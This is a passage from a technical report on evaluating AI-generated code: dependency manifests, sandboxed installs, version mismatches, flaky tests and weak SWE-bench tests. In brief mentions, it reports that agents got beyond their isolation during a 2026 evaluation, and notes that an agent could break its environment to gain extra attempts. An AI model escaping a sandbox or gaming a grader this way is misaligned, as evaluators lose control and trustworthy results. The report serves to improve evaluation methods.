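| Documentation added to the prompt | 58.5% | 59.4% (Claude 4 Sonnet) |
| Coding assistant | 55.5% (Goose) | 55.5% (Goose with GPT-4.1) |
| Agent with web search and code execution | Not tested | 55.3% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Revision after failing the visible test | 63.4% | 70.4% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |

Running code helped agents more consistently than searching the web. With the same search engine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 41.7% to 55.3% when it could also run its code with the right packages installed. Documentation probably helped more than it would in everyday use, because the search covered only 536 documents that the researchers had selected for these tasks.

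Part of the gain from revision is specific to the visible tests. Revision raised GPT-4.1's pass rate from 49.1% to 76.8% on those tests, but only from 48.5% to 63.4% on hidden ones.

The researchers also counted how often an answer used every function in the reference solution. o1 did so in 42.1% of its answers, although 51.2% passed the hidden tests. At least 9% of its answers therefore passed without using every function in the reference, and a grader that compared function names with the reference solution would have marked them wrong.

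The website lists no model newer than Claude 4 Sonnet, so these scores shouldn't be used to judge current assistants. The most recent version-specific results for strong models cover only Qiskit, a quantum computing library. In *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions*, Rasyidi and Faiz (2026) asked 17 models to write code for Qiskit 0.43, 1.3 or 2.0. Claude Opus 4.7's code passed 72% of the time for version 0.43, 43% for 1.3 and 85% for 2.0. The tests were light, mostly checking that the code ran and returned the right kind of object.

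### When the grader has the wrong version

Rasyidi and Faiz ran every answer in all three versions. When they asked GPT-5.4, running in the coding agent Codex, for code for version 1.3, 25% of its answers passed in that version, but 69% of the same answers passed in version 2.0. A grader with only version 2.0 installed would have made the code seem much better suited to the user's version than it was.

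Part of this difference arises because the researchers counted deprecation warnings, which mean that a feature is due for removal, as failures even if the code otherwise worked. Such warnings made up 303 of the 630 failures for GPT-5.4 in Codex across all requests and versions. The 25% therefore doesn't mean that the other answers called functions missing from version 1.3. Counting warnings makes sense for code that has to keep working after an upgrade, but a check of whether functions exist should report them separately.

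Testing with the wrong version can also make correct code look wrong. If a project requires pandas 1.5, a grader with pandas 3.0 will reject a correct call to `append` and record a hallucination that the user would never encounter. The PyTorch task shows the opposite problem, since an answer that calls `log_ndtr` would pass on a grader with version 1.11 but fail for the user with 1.9.0.

Type checkers have the same weakness, because the stubs may come from a separate package with its own version number. If the installed library is pandas 1.5 but the stubs describe 2.0, Pyright will flag the correct call to `append`. An evaluator should therefore record the versions of both the library and the stubs. Matching them doesn't catch every version problem. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that some updates keep a function but change its result without raising an error.

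The simplest way to avoid a mismatch is to name the version in the prompt and install the same version in the grader, as Misra and colleagues did. Many real requests don't mention a version, so the assistant has to choose one. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) treats the quality of that choice as a separate question from whether the code fits a given version. If neither the user nor the assistant specifies a version, the evaluator can run the code in an older and a newer environment and report both results. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) sets up such pairs of environments for BigCodeBench tasks whose libraries have changed. Code that passes in only one environment may work for some users and fail for others, which a single pass or fail would not show.

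## Installing the dependencies and running the code in isolation

To check whether an assistant's list of packages is complete and whether those packages install together, an evaluator has to install them on a machine with nothing else installed and then run the program. A type checker can't check either of these things.

### A clean run, step by step

Evaluators usually do this in a container. A container starts from an image, a saved copy of a file system, so every run can begin from the same state. One run looks like this:

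```text
start a new container from an image with only the language runtime
copy in the assistant's code and manifest

open the network to the package registry only
install everything in the manifest
save the log, the exit status and the list of installed packages

close the network
run the program on known input
save the log, the exit status, the running time and the peak memory

copy the logs out and destroy the container
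```

The exit status is a number that a program returns when it ends. Zero means it reported no error, and any other number means it failed or something stopped it. For example, 137 on Linux usually means the system killed the program, often for using too much memory. Zero is weak evidence of success because a file that only defines a function also returns zero, so the run step has to call the function.

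Destroying the container after each program matters because leftover packages can hide a missing dependency in the next one. If one project installs pandas and the next uses it without listing it, the second project will still run.

Many responses contain code but no manifest. The evaluator can ask for a manifest in the prompt or infer the packages from the imports. Inferring the packages tests the code but not the assistant's dependency list, so results from the two methods should be reported separately.

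### Isolation has to begin before installation

Installing a package can run code. A Python package published as source can include a build script, which pip runs, and an npm package can name scripts for npm to run during installation. Even downloading a package without installing it can run code, because pip sometimes has to run the build script to determine the package's dependencies. If an evaluator installs everything on a laptop and runs only the finished program in a container, a squatted package could copy the laptop's passwords during installation.

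The option `--only-binary :all:` stops pip from installing source packages, and `--ignore-scripts` stops npm from running install scripts. Some legitimate packages then fail to install. These options protect only until the first import, which runs the package's code.

A container starts quickly, but it shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is harder to escape, but it starts more slowly and uses more memory. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) combined the two by running containers on a rented cloud machine. In either a container or a virtual machine, the program should run under an ordinary user account, with no shared folders and no passwords or access keys within reach. Isolation can fail even at a large laboratory. METR (2026), an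 organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated agents that had got beyond their supposed isolation in a July 2026 OpenAI evaluation.

### Live registry or dated mirror, network on or off

Installing from the live registry shows what a user would get today, but the result can change from one day to the next. If a manifest lists pandas without a version, the installer could choose pandas 2 on 20 January 2026 and pandas 3 two days later.

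A dated mirror is a copy of the registry as it stood on a chosen day. It makes the run repeatable and leaves out any package name registered after the model wrote its code. However, it takes up storage, and an agent that correctly used a newer release will fail the check. A date filter takes less storage. The Python package manager uv has `--exclude-newer` and npm has `--before`, and both ignore releases after a chosen date, but neither can restore a package that its publisher has deleted.

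A test can change even when its image is saved, if it relies on anything outside the image. Version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, supplied fixed images, but the tasks could still reach the internet. The release notes for version 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026) list nine tasks, out of 89, whose external dependencies had changed since the benchmark was built.

Disabling network access after installation stops the program from sending data out or fetching a ready-made answer, but it also breaks programs that need the internet. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) repeated 1,929 archived evaluations of code changes without a network. Nine of the new verdicts differed from the archived ones because the tests had to fetch a web address.

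The same researchers tested whether an offline grader rejects valid code, using changes to real software projects that the benchmark SWE-bench Pro had already accepted. Switching off the network affected the set-up for 59 changes, all in Go, and the offline grader rejected none of them. With a sample of 59, the true rejection rate could still be as high as about 5%.

An offline grader can also keep a local store of packages. When Ding and colleagues filled one with only the packages that the reference solutions needed, the grader rejected 6 of 15 accepted changes. All six passed again once the researchers added the packages that each change had asked for. On one task, models had used a version of a library that the reference solution did not include. The researchers had picked tasks where they expected this problem, so 6 in 15 is not an estimate of how common it is. Every reference solution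 passed with the same store, so an evaluator who tested only those would have missed the problem.

### Why a prepared environment hides missing packages

Many benchmarks run code in an image where the maintainers have already installed everything the task needs. This is a reasonable way to test a program's logic, but it doesn't test the assistant's manifest. Suppose the brightness program came with a manifest that lists OpenCV but not pandas. The program would pass in an image that includes pandas and fail for the user at the second line.

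A prepared image can also supply operating system libraries that pip does not install. Vangala and Malik point out that `opencv-python` needs one called `libGL.so`, a graphics library. In a bare container, `import cv2` can therefore fail with an `ImportError` even though the import and the manifest are both correct. Whether this counts as the assistant's mistake depends on what information about the machine the prompt included.

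Vangala and Malik told the agents that the machine would be a clean copy of Ubuntu Linux with only the language runtime. Their C++ image had no development files for common libraries such as OpenSSL or SQLite. Claude Code had 32 C++ projects that failed at the first attempt, 28 of them because a system library was missing. Missing libraries also caused 5 of Codex's 28 failures, but none of Gemini's 10. The agents repaired all 33 of these projects after seeing the error messages. Testing on a machine with the usual libraries installed would not have revealed the problem.

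Setting up the environment can also be a separate task for agents. *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the source code of an existing project and a container with only the operating system and the language runtime. The agents set up between 45% (MiniMax-M2.7) and 78% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the projects perfectly.

When the agents also had to fix a bug and write tests in the same session, no model completed more than 14% of the tasks perfectly. This drop is weak evidence of installation problems, since five of the six models' environments scored about 90% or more when the evaluators ran them. Those scores were high partly because the agents noticed set-up faults while running their own code and corrected them.

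### Packages declared, installed and loaded

A successful run shows that the manifest was sufficient on that machine. It doesn't show whether the manifest was accurate. For that, Vangala and Malik compare three lists:

- **Declared packages** are those in the assistant's first manifest.
- **Installed packages** are those that the package manager reports after installing the final manifest, including any that other packages require.
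- **Loaded packages** are those whose files the program opens while it runs. The researchers record them with a tracing tool, Sciunit, which watches the program's requests to the operating system.

A phantom dependency is a package that the assistant declared but the program did not load. A hidden dependency is one that the program loaded but the assistant did not declare. A surplus dependency, which Vangala and Malik call "bloat", is one that the package manager installed but the program did not load.

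In their example, the manifest lists only pandas, but pip also installs numpy, python-dateutil, pytz, tzdata and six, which pandas or one of its dependencies requires. (The exact list depends on the version of pandas.) That makes six installed packages for one declared package, a ratio of 6.0.

Suppose the program then loads every installed package except tzdata, which contains time-zone data. It has no phantom dependencies, since it used pandas. Four of the five loaded packages are hidden (80%), and one of the six installed packages is surplus (17%).

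This manifest works despite its hidden rate of 80%, because pip installed the four hidden packages automatically. But someone who uses the manifest to check for security flaws or licence terms would overlook most of the code that runs. The hidden packages matter for running the program only if the package manager didn't install them either, in which case the program depends on something that happened to be on the machine.

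The ratio of 6.0 is just as easy to misread. If the assistant had listed all six packages, the ratio would have been 1.0 for the same installed environment.

### What a trace cannot see

A trace covers only the part of the program that runs. Vangala and Malik illustrate this with a C++ program that uses one library if the user types `--matrix` and a different one if the user types `--json`. Tracing the first command makes the second library look like a phantom. They assume such cases are rare but don't measure how often they occur. An evaluator who deletes a phantom package after a single trace may break a feature that the trace didn't cover.

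The fix is to trace several runs that use different features and combine the results. A test suite is convenient for this, but only if the tracer ignores packages that only the tests need.

Tracing misses many C++ libraries because they consist of header files. The compiler copies these into the finished program, which never opens them as separate files. The most popular C++ library in the study, `nlohmann_json`, appeared in 65 manifests of working projects but in none of the traces. The study's figures for phantom C++ dependencies are therefore of little use. Java programs have a related problem, because a build tool can pack every library into one large file. Vangala and Malik solved it by unpacking the libraries before tracing.

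Loading a package also doesn't prove that the program needs it, because some libraries load optional packages if they are present. A trace alone therefore can't establish that a package was necessary, although Vangala and Malik describe the traced set as necessary and sufficient for the run. To test whether a package was necessary, the evaluator would have to remove it and run the program again.

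### How often generated projects run unmodified

The three-list comparison grew out of an earlier study, in which Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, gave 100 prompts to Claude Code with Opus 4.1, Codex, and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt asked for a complete project with all its dependencies. The researchers installed what the agents had listed and ran the 300 projects without changing anything. These are the shares that worked:

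| Agent | Python | JavaScript | Java | All projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 80.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 73.0% |
| Gemini | 100.0% | 71.4% | 28.0% | 72.0% |
| Codex | 87.5% | 54.3% | 24.0% | 60.0% |
| All agents | 89.2% | 61.9% | 44.0% | 68.3% |

Missing packages caused few of the failures. Of the 300 projects, 95 did not count as successes. Of those, 50 had bugs in the code, 10 lacked a dependency, and 14 ran but needed an outside service, such as a database, that the test machine did not provide. Counting those 14 as successes would raise the success rate from 68% to 73%.

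The gap between languages is hard to interpret because each language had its own prompts, so the Java tasks may have been harder. The paper also reports that the average project used 13.5 times as many packages as it declared. But its figures by language are inconsistent, with Python at 2.5 in one place and 12.3 in another, so none of these ratios is safe to reuse.

In their 2026 study, Vangala and Malik corrected the problem with the prompts. They wrote 50 tasks that could each be solved in Python, Java, JavaScript or C++, and gave every task to Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist in all four languages, which produced 600 projects. They ran all of Claude Code's tasks twice more in fresh conversations, bringing the total to 1,000. If a project failed, they copied the error message back to the agent, up to ten times. They did all of this by hand because they expected an automatic script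 to hide some failures and cause others.

After these repairs, nearly all the code ran. Claude Code's success rate was 100% in all four languages, and the lowest rate was 94%, for Codex in C++. First attempts were much less reliable. Claude Code's success rate was 96% in JavaScript, 86% in Python, 36% in C++ and 18% in Java. Gemini's was 84% in JavaScript and 80% in C++, but only 32% in Python.

Some of these figures are much lower than those in the earlier table. Gemini fell from 100% to 32% in Python, and Claude Code fell from 80% to 18% in Java. The agents probably did not become so much worse in a year. The newer study used different tasks and a machine with fewer packages installed than the 2025 machine, which had 91 before each test. Its prompt also required an exact version number for every package, including indirect dependencies. One wrong number can stop an installation, so the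 stricter prompt may have caused some of the failures, although neither study tested this. The 2025 paper recommends choosing an agent to suit the programming language, but these reversals are a good reason to ignore that advice.

### Different manifests for the same task

Vangala and Malik also measured how far the agents agreed on which packages to use. They divided the number of packages that two manifests share by the total number of distinct packages across the two. If one manifest lists pandas and numpy and the other lists pandas and requests, the agreement is one in three, or 33%. In JavaScript, the average agreement between Codex and Gemini was 7%. Across the four languages, about 53% of the pairs shared no packages.

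Claude Code also never produced the same list of packages in all three attempts at a task, and the average agreement between attempts was 7% to 14%, depending on the language.

Two programs can use different libraries and both work, and nearly all of these did in the end, so low agreement doesn't imply error. Small manifests can also score very low over a small difference. If one agent uses only the standard library and another uses one package, their agreement is zero. Low agreement still matters in practice, because a company that reviews the security of one generated project learns little about the next one, even if the prompt and the agent are the same.

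About 5% of the packages declared in Python and Java manifests were phantoms, compared with 49% in JavaScript. The JavaScript figure comes mostly from Codex and Gemini. On average, the trace confirmed 93% of the packages that Claude Code declared in a project, but only 21% of Codex's and 4% of Gemini's. It would be odd for an agent to list packages and then use almost none of them, and a traced run that did very little, such as printing a help message, would produce the same pattern. The Codex and Gemini figures therefore need to be checked by hand before anyone relies on them.

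Some of the declared packages were certainly avoidable. Claude Code declared an outside package for about 92% of the tasks that the researchers had marked in advance as needing only the standard library. The prompt asked for a file listing all dependencies, which may have encouraged the agent to add some.

### Failures caused by the test machine

A correct program can fail because the machine ran out of memory or the network dropped. The best measurement of this effect for coding agents is Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*. Anthropic noticed that its Terminal-Bench scores did not match the official ones. The mismatch came from how its system enforced memory limits.

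Container systems have two settings for memory. One is the amount they reserve for a container, and the other is the amount at which they kill it. Anthropic had set both to the figure in the benchmark's specification, so a container died if it went over that figure even for a moment. The company then ran the same model on the same tasks with six different allowances. Three of them show the pattern:

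| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the specification | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher |

Giving agents up to three times the specified resources prevented crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the agents that crashed had not been on track to a correct answer. Above three times, the score rose faster than the errors fell, and agents could use methods that a smaller machine can't run. On one statistics task, some models began by installing pandas and several other large packages, and under a tight limit they ran out of memory before writing any code. Models that did the mathematics with the standard library were unaffected.

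A memory limit therefore adds some noise to the score, but it is also part of the test. Anthropic recommends stating both settings and leaving enough room between them to make crashes rare without changing the score. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, that meant a ceiling of three times the specification. Anthropic also advises scepticism about differences of less than 3 percentage points between models unless their set-ups match.

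Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, use a rule that needs less testing. They measure the resources that the reference solution and its tests use, and set the limit to at least 1.5 times that amount. This guarantees that the reference solution fits within the limit, but a correct solution that works differently may need more.

Time limits can have an even larger effect. Buchanan and colleagues compared harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools. With GPT-5.4, two harnesses scored 20 percentage points apart under the normal time limit but did equally well when the agents had longer. With GPT-5.4 mini, a gap of 30 points shrank to 5. The lower-scoring harness was mostly slower rather than less capable. Terminal-Bench version 4.0 now gives every task eight hours, and the strongest models rarely reach the limit. The drawback is that a program stuck in a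 loop can occupy a machine for all eight hours.

These large effects come from agents working inside the container. Results vary much less when the code is already finished. Ding and colleagues ran each of their 1,929 archived evaluations three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor. Only two evaluations gave inconsistent results, both on the same task. An evaluator who only runs code that an assistant has already written can therefore expect less trouble from slow processors, but may still run short of memory. Ding and colleagues lost four JavaScript tasks from another experiment because the tests needed more than 8 gigabytes.

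### Flaky tests and repeated runs

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Common causes are timing, random numbers and the order in which tests run. If a test fails at random one time in ten, it will pass three runs in a row 73% of the time, so running everything three times will usually not reveal the problem. Taking the majority of the three results is still worthwhile, because it lowers the chance of a wrong failure from 10% to about 3%.

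Every program needs the same number of runs. If the evaluator reruns only the failures and accepts any later pass, a program with a real fault that appears half the time has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

More runs on the same machine may not reveal that a test is flaky. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) used different hardware to rerun 137 tests that an earlier study had found flaky. Only 62 (45%) were flaky there, and 61 gave the same result in all 100 runs. A test that fails at random 3% of the time has about a 95% chance of failing at least once in 100 runs, so most of the 61 either fail very rarely or depend on something about the original machine.

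Other tests give the same result every time on one machine but a different result on another. *A Systematic Evaluation of Environmental Flakiness in JavaScript Tests* (2026) found 28 tests whose result changed with the operating system, the browser or the version of Node.js. Ding and colleagues had seven verdicts that disagreed with the archive in all six runs on one machine but agreed with it on a second machine, and they could not find out why. When they used newly built images, 16 of the 1,929 majority verdicts changed. Running the code on a second machine is therefore a better use of time than running it a tenth time on the first.

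### Separating the machine's failures from the assistant's

Evaluators need to decide which failed runs count before they see any results, because they may be tempted to blame the machine when a model they favour fails. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on server maintenance, repeats any run that fails during set-up and gives the failed run no score. Once the agent starts work, every failure counts, including those caused by damage the agent does to its own environment. Otherwise an agent could get another attempt by breaking something.

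*BrainBench* (2026), a benchmark that includes code for analysing brain recordings, sorts failures by cause. Its evaluators repeat a run if the container doesn't start or a model service has a temporary fault. Invalid code and running out of time count against the model.

For generated code, a workable rule combines the two approaches. A failure belongs to the machine if it happened before the assistant's packages began to install, or if there is independent evidence of a fault, such as a registry that was down at the time. All other failures belong to the assistant unless a further check shows otherwise:

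| What the log shows | What to check | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| The container did not start | Nothing, since no generated code ran | Repeat without a score |
| The registry timed out or returned a server error | Whether it answers another machine | Repeat without a score |
| The registry lacks the package or version | The live registry, if the run used a mirror | Assistant's failure, unless the mirror was too old |
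| A system library is missing | What the prompt revealed about the machine | Assistant's failure if the prompt described it correctly |
| The system killed the program for memory or time | Whether it finishes with three times the limit | Assistant's failure if it still doesn't finish, or if the prompt stated the limit |
| The test result varies | Whether the reference solution varies too | Remove the test if it does |

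The most useful check is to run the reference solution in the same environment before running any generated code. Ding and colleagues kept a task only if the reference solution passed three times and the unchanged project failed three times. If the reference solution fails, results for that task are meaningless. Even if it passes, the environment may still cause a different correct answer to fail, as the store of Go packages did, so missing packages and processes killed for using too much memory need their own checks.

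The number of repeats also needs a limit. After three failed attempts, for example, the evaluator can record "no verdict" and publish the number of such cases for each model. A model whose programs use a lot of memory or install many packages will probably have more of these cases, so leaving them out without saying so could make its results look better than they are.

When an evaluator repairs the grader, some old results may still be valid. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show what has to be redone. A change to the first number means the tasks or the agents' environment changed, so everyone has to run the agents again. A change to the second means only the grading changed, so regrading the old answers is enough. A change to the third leaves existing results valid. Regrading is far cheaper than asking the models for new code, but it is possible only if the evaluator kept every response,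 manifest and image.

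## When tests pass wrong code

Once the environment is reliable, the score depends on the tests. A wrong program can pass if the tests use the wrong inputs, as with the single-image test of the brightness function. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports, because many teams have published their agents' answers for others to check.

### How SWE-bench grades a fix

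Each SWE-bench task comes from a past change to one of 12 open-source Python projects. Somebody reported a problem (an issue) on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a developer submitted a fix, along with tests, as a pull request. The agent receives the issue and the project as it stood before the fix. It then produces a patch, a set of edits to the code. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the agent has not seen:

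- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the original code and pass with the developer's fix. They check whether the patch solves the reported problem.
- **Pass-to-pass tests** pass both before and after the fix. They check whether the patch breaks anything else.

A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both groups. The full benchmark has 2,294 tasks, but most published scores cover either SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, or SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500. OpenAI released Verified in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks and filtered out those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

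Passing is weaker evidence of correct code than it seems, because the developers wrote the tests to check their own fixes and had little reason to anticipate mistakes someone else might make.

### A wrong patch for seaborn

The main example in *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a task from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. The task was to make seaborn's `PolyFit` feature, which fits a curve to a set of points, handle missing values. A correct fix ignores a point if either its x or its y is missing. An agent from IBM instead wrote code that removes missing values from the x and y lists separately, then raises an error if the lists have different lengths.

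The benchmark's test includes only points for which both values are missing. Suppose the data are (1, 10), (2, 20), (3, 30) and (4, 40), and some values are then lost:

| Missing values | x list after the wrong patch | y list after the wrong patch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both values of the second point | 1, 3, 4 | 10, 30, 40 | Correct |
| Only the x of the second point | 1, 3, 4 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | Error |
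| The x of the second point and the y of the third | 1, 3, 4 | 10, 20, 40 | Wrong curve, no error |

The original test covers only the first case, so the patch passes. Yu and colleagues added a test for the second case, which the patch fails. The third case could do more harm because the patch pairs 3 with 20, so the user gets a plausible curve through a point that was never in the data.

### Adding tests to find wrong patches

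Researchers first measured this weakness on much smaller tasks. In 2023, EvalPlus gave the HumanEval benchmark about 80 times as many tests, creating some of them by altering existing inputs, such as repeating an item in a list. This method doesn't transfer directly to SWE-bench, where a new test has to go in the right file and load the right parts of a large project.

UTBoost gives a language model, GPT-4o, the issue, the project's structure and the existing tests. The model picks a place for a new test and writes it. UTBoost then runs the test on the reference solution and on patches that had passed the benchmark. If the results differ, two researchers read the test and the patch to decide whether the original tests were too weak.

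Researchers found 36 tasks with inadequate tests across SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 599 passing patches for the affected tasks in Lite, of which 170 (28%) were wrong. For the affected tasks in Verified, 92 of 584 passing patches (16%) were wrong.

The researchers also found a fault in SWE-bench's grader, which searches the test log for text patterns to determine which tests passed. If a log entry ran over two lines, the grader could record a description such as "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. These errors affected the lists of required tests for more than half of the tasks. Correcting them exposed 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified, some of which the new tests had also caught. Together, the new tests and the corrected grader exposed 345 wrong patches, 176 in Lite and 169 in Verified.

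Even so, the leading scores hardly changed. The top agent's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, which tied it with the second-place agent. But UTBoost had found weak tests in only 26 of the 500 Verified tasks, and a later study suggests that it missed most of the weak tests.

In March 2026, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the same tests more aggressively:

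1. GPT-5 writes new tests from the issue, the reference solution and the original tests.
2. It rewrites tests that depend on an incidental detail of the reference solution, such as the wording of an error message.
3. A program finds the lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, within the same function or class. GPT-5 writes tests for any of these lines that the existing tests never run.
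4. GPT-5 then creates "mutants", altered versions of the reference solution that still pass the original tests but are meant to contain a subtle fault.
5. Three language models vote on whether each mutant really behaves differently from the reference solution. If a faulty mutant passes, GPT-5 writes a test to catch it. If a harmless one fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

The researchers collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (20%), whereas UTBoost's tests rejected only 105. The agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points, and all 30 changed rank. These are the results for the original top five:

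| Agent | Original score | Score with stronger tests | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1st to 5th |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2nd to 1st |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 3rd to 8th |
| EPAM's agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 63.8% | 4th to 3rd |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 5th to 6th |

Only 2.4 points separated these agents at the start, so modest differences in how they handled unusual cases were enough to reorder them.

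An evaluator can get much of this benefit with less work. The first batch of generated tests exposed wrong patches in 190 tasks, compared with 251 for the full procedure. A harder benchmark also may not have better tests. Agents started with far lower scores on SWE-bench Pro, and on a sample of 150 of its tasks their scores still dropped by an average of 16.5 points.

The 20% figure depends on the new tests being fair. When the researchers inspected them, they found 53 tasks whose tests required something specific to the reference solution. They corrected these tests before calculating the main results. Leaving out the 53 tasks lowers the count to 1,683 patches, or 15%.

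Some of the remaining rejections are also debatable. In the paper's main example, the issue was a request to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password. The new test rejects 25 patches because they don't convert non-text passwords, such as integers, to text. The reference solution does, but the issue as the paper summarises it never mentions such passwords, so a patch that fails this test may still do everything the user asked for.

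### Whether a maintainer would merge the patch

In March 2026, METR asked four maintainers, who look after the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects, to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that their projects had already merged, meaning accepted into the official code.

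The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human fixes, so METR used that figure as the baseline. For example, if they would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, the models' merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below their SWE-bench scores. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

But the proportion of rejected patches can't serve as a false-pass rate, because maintainers could reject a correct patch for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. They could also reject a patch because it did not solve the problem or broke other code. They turned down about a third of the human fixes too, but rated most as close to acceptable.

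METR also notes that agents may be able to do better than its result shows. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer normally revises a fix after review.

Some benchmarks now directly grade whether code is fit to merge. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a solution gets zero if it fails any essential criterion, and otherwise earns a score based on a weighted list of criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 led the published results with 45.5%. Such a score can help someone choose an agent for a shared project, but it doesn't show how many points were lost because code didn't work.

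### How one well-chosen input changes the result

Chen and colleagues studied how to choose better test inputs in advance, whereas the SWE-bench studies looked for weak tests after agents had passed them. They wrote 73 tasks based on 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database program SQLite. In each task, a program meets some requirement on an old version of the software, and the repaired program must meet the same requirement on a newer version. The release note describes what changed. Seven tasks are controls in which the update makes no difference, and another seven have no correct repair.

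One documented change made Python's `sum` function more accurate. Suppose a program must reproduce the totals in an old ledger. For entries of 1.50 and 2.25, both the old and new versions of `sum` return 3.75, so the unrepaired program passes. For ten entries of 0.1, Python 3.9 returns 0.9999999999999999 but Python 3.12 returns 1.0, so the unrepaired program fails. The ten entries are called an edge input because the documented change affects their total, unlike that of a typical input such as the first pair. Chen and colleagues wrote one edge input per task from the release note.

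In the main experiments, a repair was a choice from a menu of code fragments. This let the researchers run every possible repair, use hidden inputs to find the wrong ones, and calculate how many a given set of tests would release. The table shows the average share of wrong repairs released in the 52 affected tasks that they set aside for testing:

| Menu of repairs | Typical inputs only | With one edge input |
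|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.0% | 6.5% |
| Enlarged | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Enlarged, with extra options that look right | 33.7% | 5.8% |

The tests blocked no more than 1.4% of correct repairs in any of these conditions.

The 41% depends on the menu of fragments, so it doesn't apply to other code. It fell when the researchers added more fragments, because most of the new wrong repairs failed even on typical inputs. The improvement from adding one edge input varied less. On each menu, that input removed more than four fifths of the wrong repairs that typical inputs had released. In tasks based on 15 changes that the researchers added after first observing the effect, the share fell from 47.1% to 6.1%.

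A single edge input checks only one point in the range of affected inputs. The third menu included 233 extra fragments that produced the old output on typical inputs. Of the wrong programs that used them, an average of 16.8% per task still passed the edge input. Some had a limit that was slightly too high or too low, and others applied a correction too broadly. Catching such errors requires more inputs on either side of the documented limit.

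The same researchers wrote both the edge inputs and the hidden inputs from the same release notes, which may also have given the edge inputs an unfair advantage. As a check, they asked GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, to write up to three inputs per task without seeing the program or the hidden inputs. On the original menu, these inputs let through 7.0% of wrong repairs, or 9.0% without the three inputs that happened to match a hidden one. Combining the two sources caught more errors than either alone. Of 297 wrong programs built from the deceptive fragments, 31 passed the researchers' input and 24 passed GPT-5.6-luna's, but only 10 passed both.

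In a later experiment without the menu, three models wrote whole programs, with four attempts at each of the 52 tasks. The table's middle columns cover only wrong programs that ran without error on the typical input, and average the rates over the documented changes.

| Model | Wrong programs that ran | Passed typical inputs | Passed with an edge input | Wrong programs released, as a share of all attempts |
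|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 43 | 51.7% | 11.4% | 12.0%, falling to 2.9% |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 65 | 65.3% | 11.3% | 22.6%, falling to 4.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 23 | 71.3% | 48.1% | 8.2%, falling to 5.8% |

The edge input worked well for the two open models but missed almost half of GPT-5.6-luna's wrong programs, though GPT-5.6-luna made fewer mistakes. This may be because a stronger model already handles the case described in the release note, so its remaining errors lie elsewhere. GPT-5.6-luna's figures come from only 23 wrong programs for 9 documented changes, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The edge input rejected no correct programs from any of the three models.

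### Why models' own tests helped less

Coding agents often write tests for their own work. To see how well this protects against wrong repairs, Chen and colleagues returned to the original menu and had each model write test inputs before it chose a repair. They then counted the wrong repairs released in 456 attempts under each condition:

| Model | Typical inputs only | With the model's own inputs | With the researchers' edge input |
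|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 98 | 80 | 24 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71 | 47 | 8 |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 49 | 30 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 9 | 7 |

The models' own inputs lowered every count, but none of these reductions was statistically significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons.

Part of the problem was that the smaller models wrote few usable tests. GPT-5.6-luna produced valid inputs for 71 of the 73 tasks, while Qwen3-8B did so for only 30.

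A filter also removed some of the best inputs. The researchers got each expected output by running the old program on the old version. Some of those outputs might no longer be required, so they asked the models to mark such cases and dropped them. The models often marked the inputs that revealed the change. GPT-5.6-luna's own inputs let through 15.3% of all possible wrong repairs with the filter and 5.4% without it.

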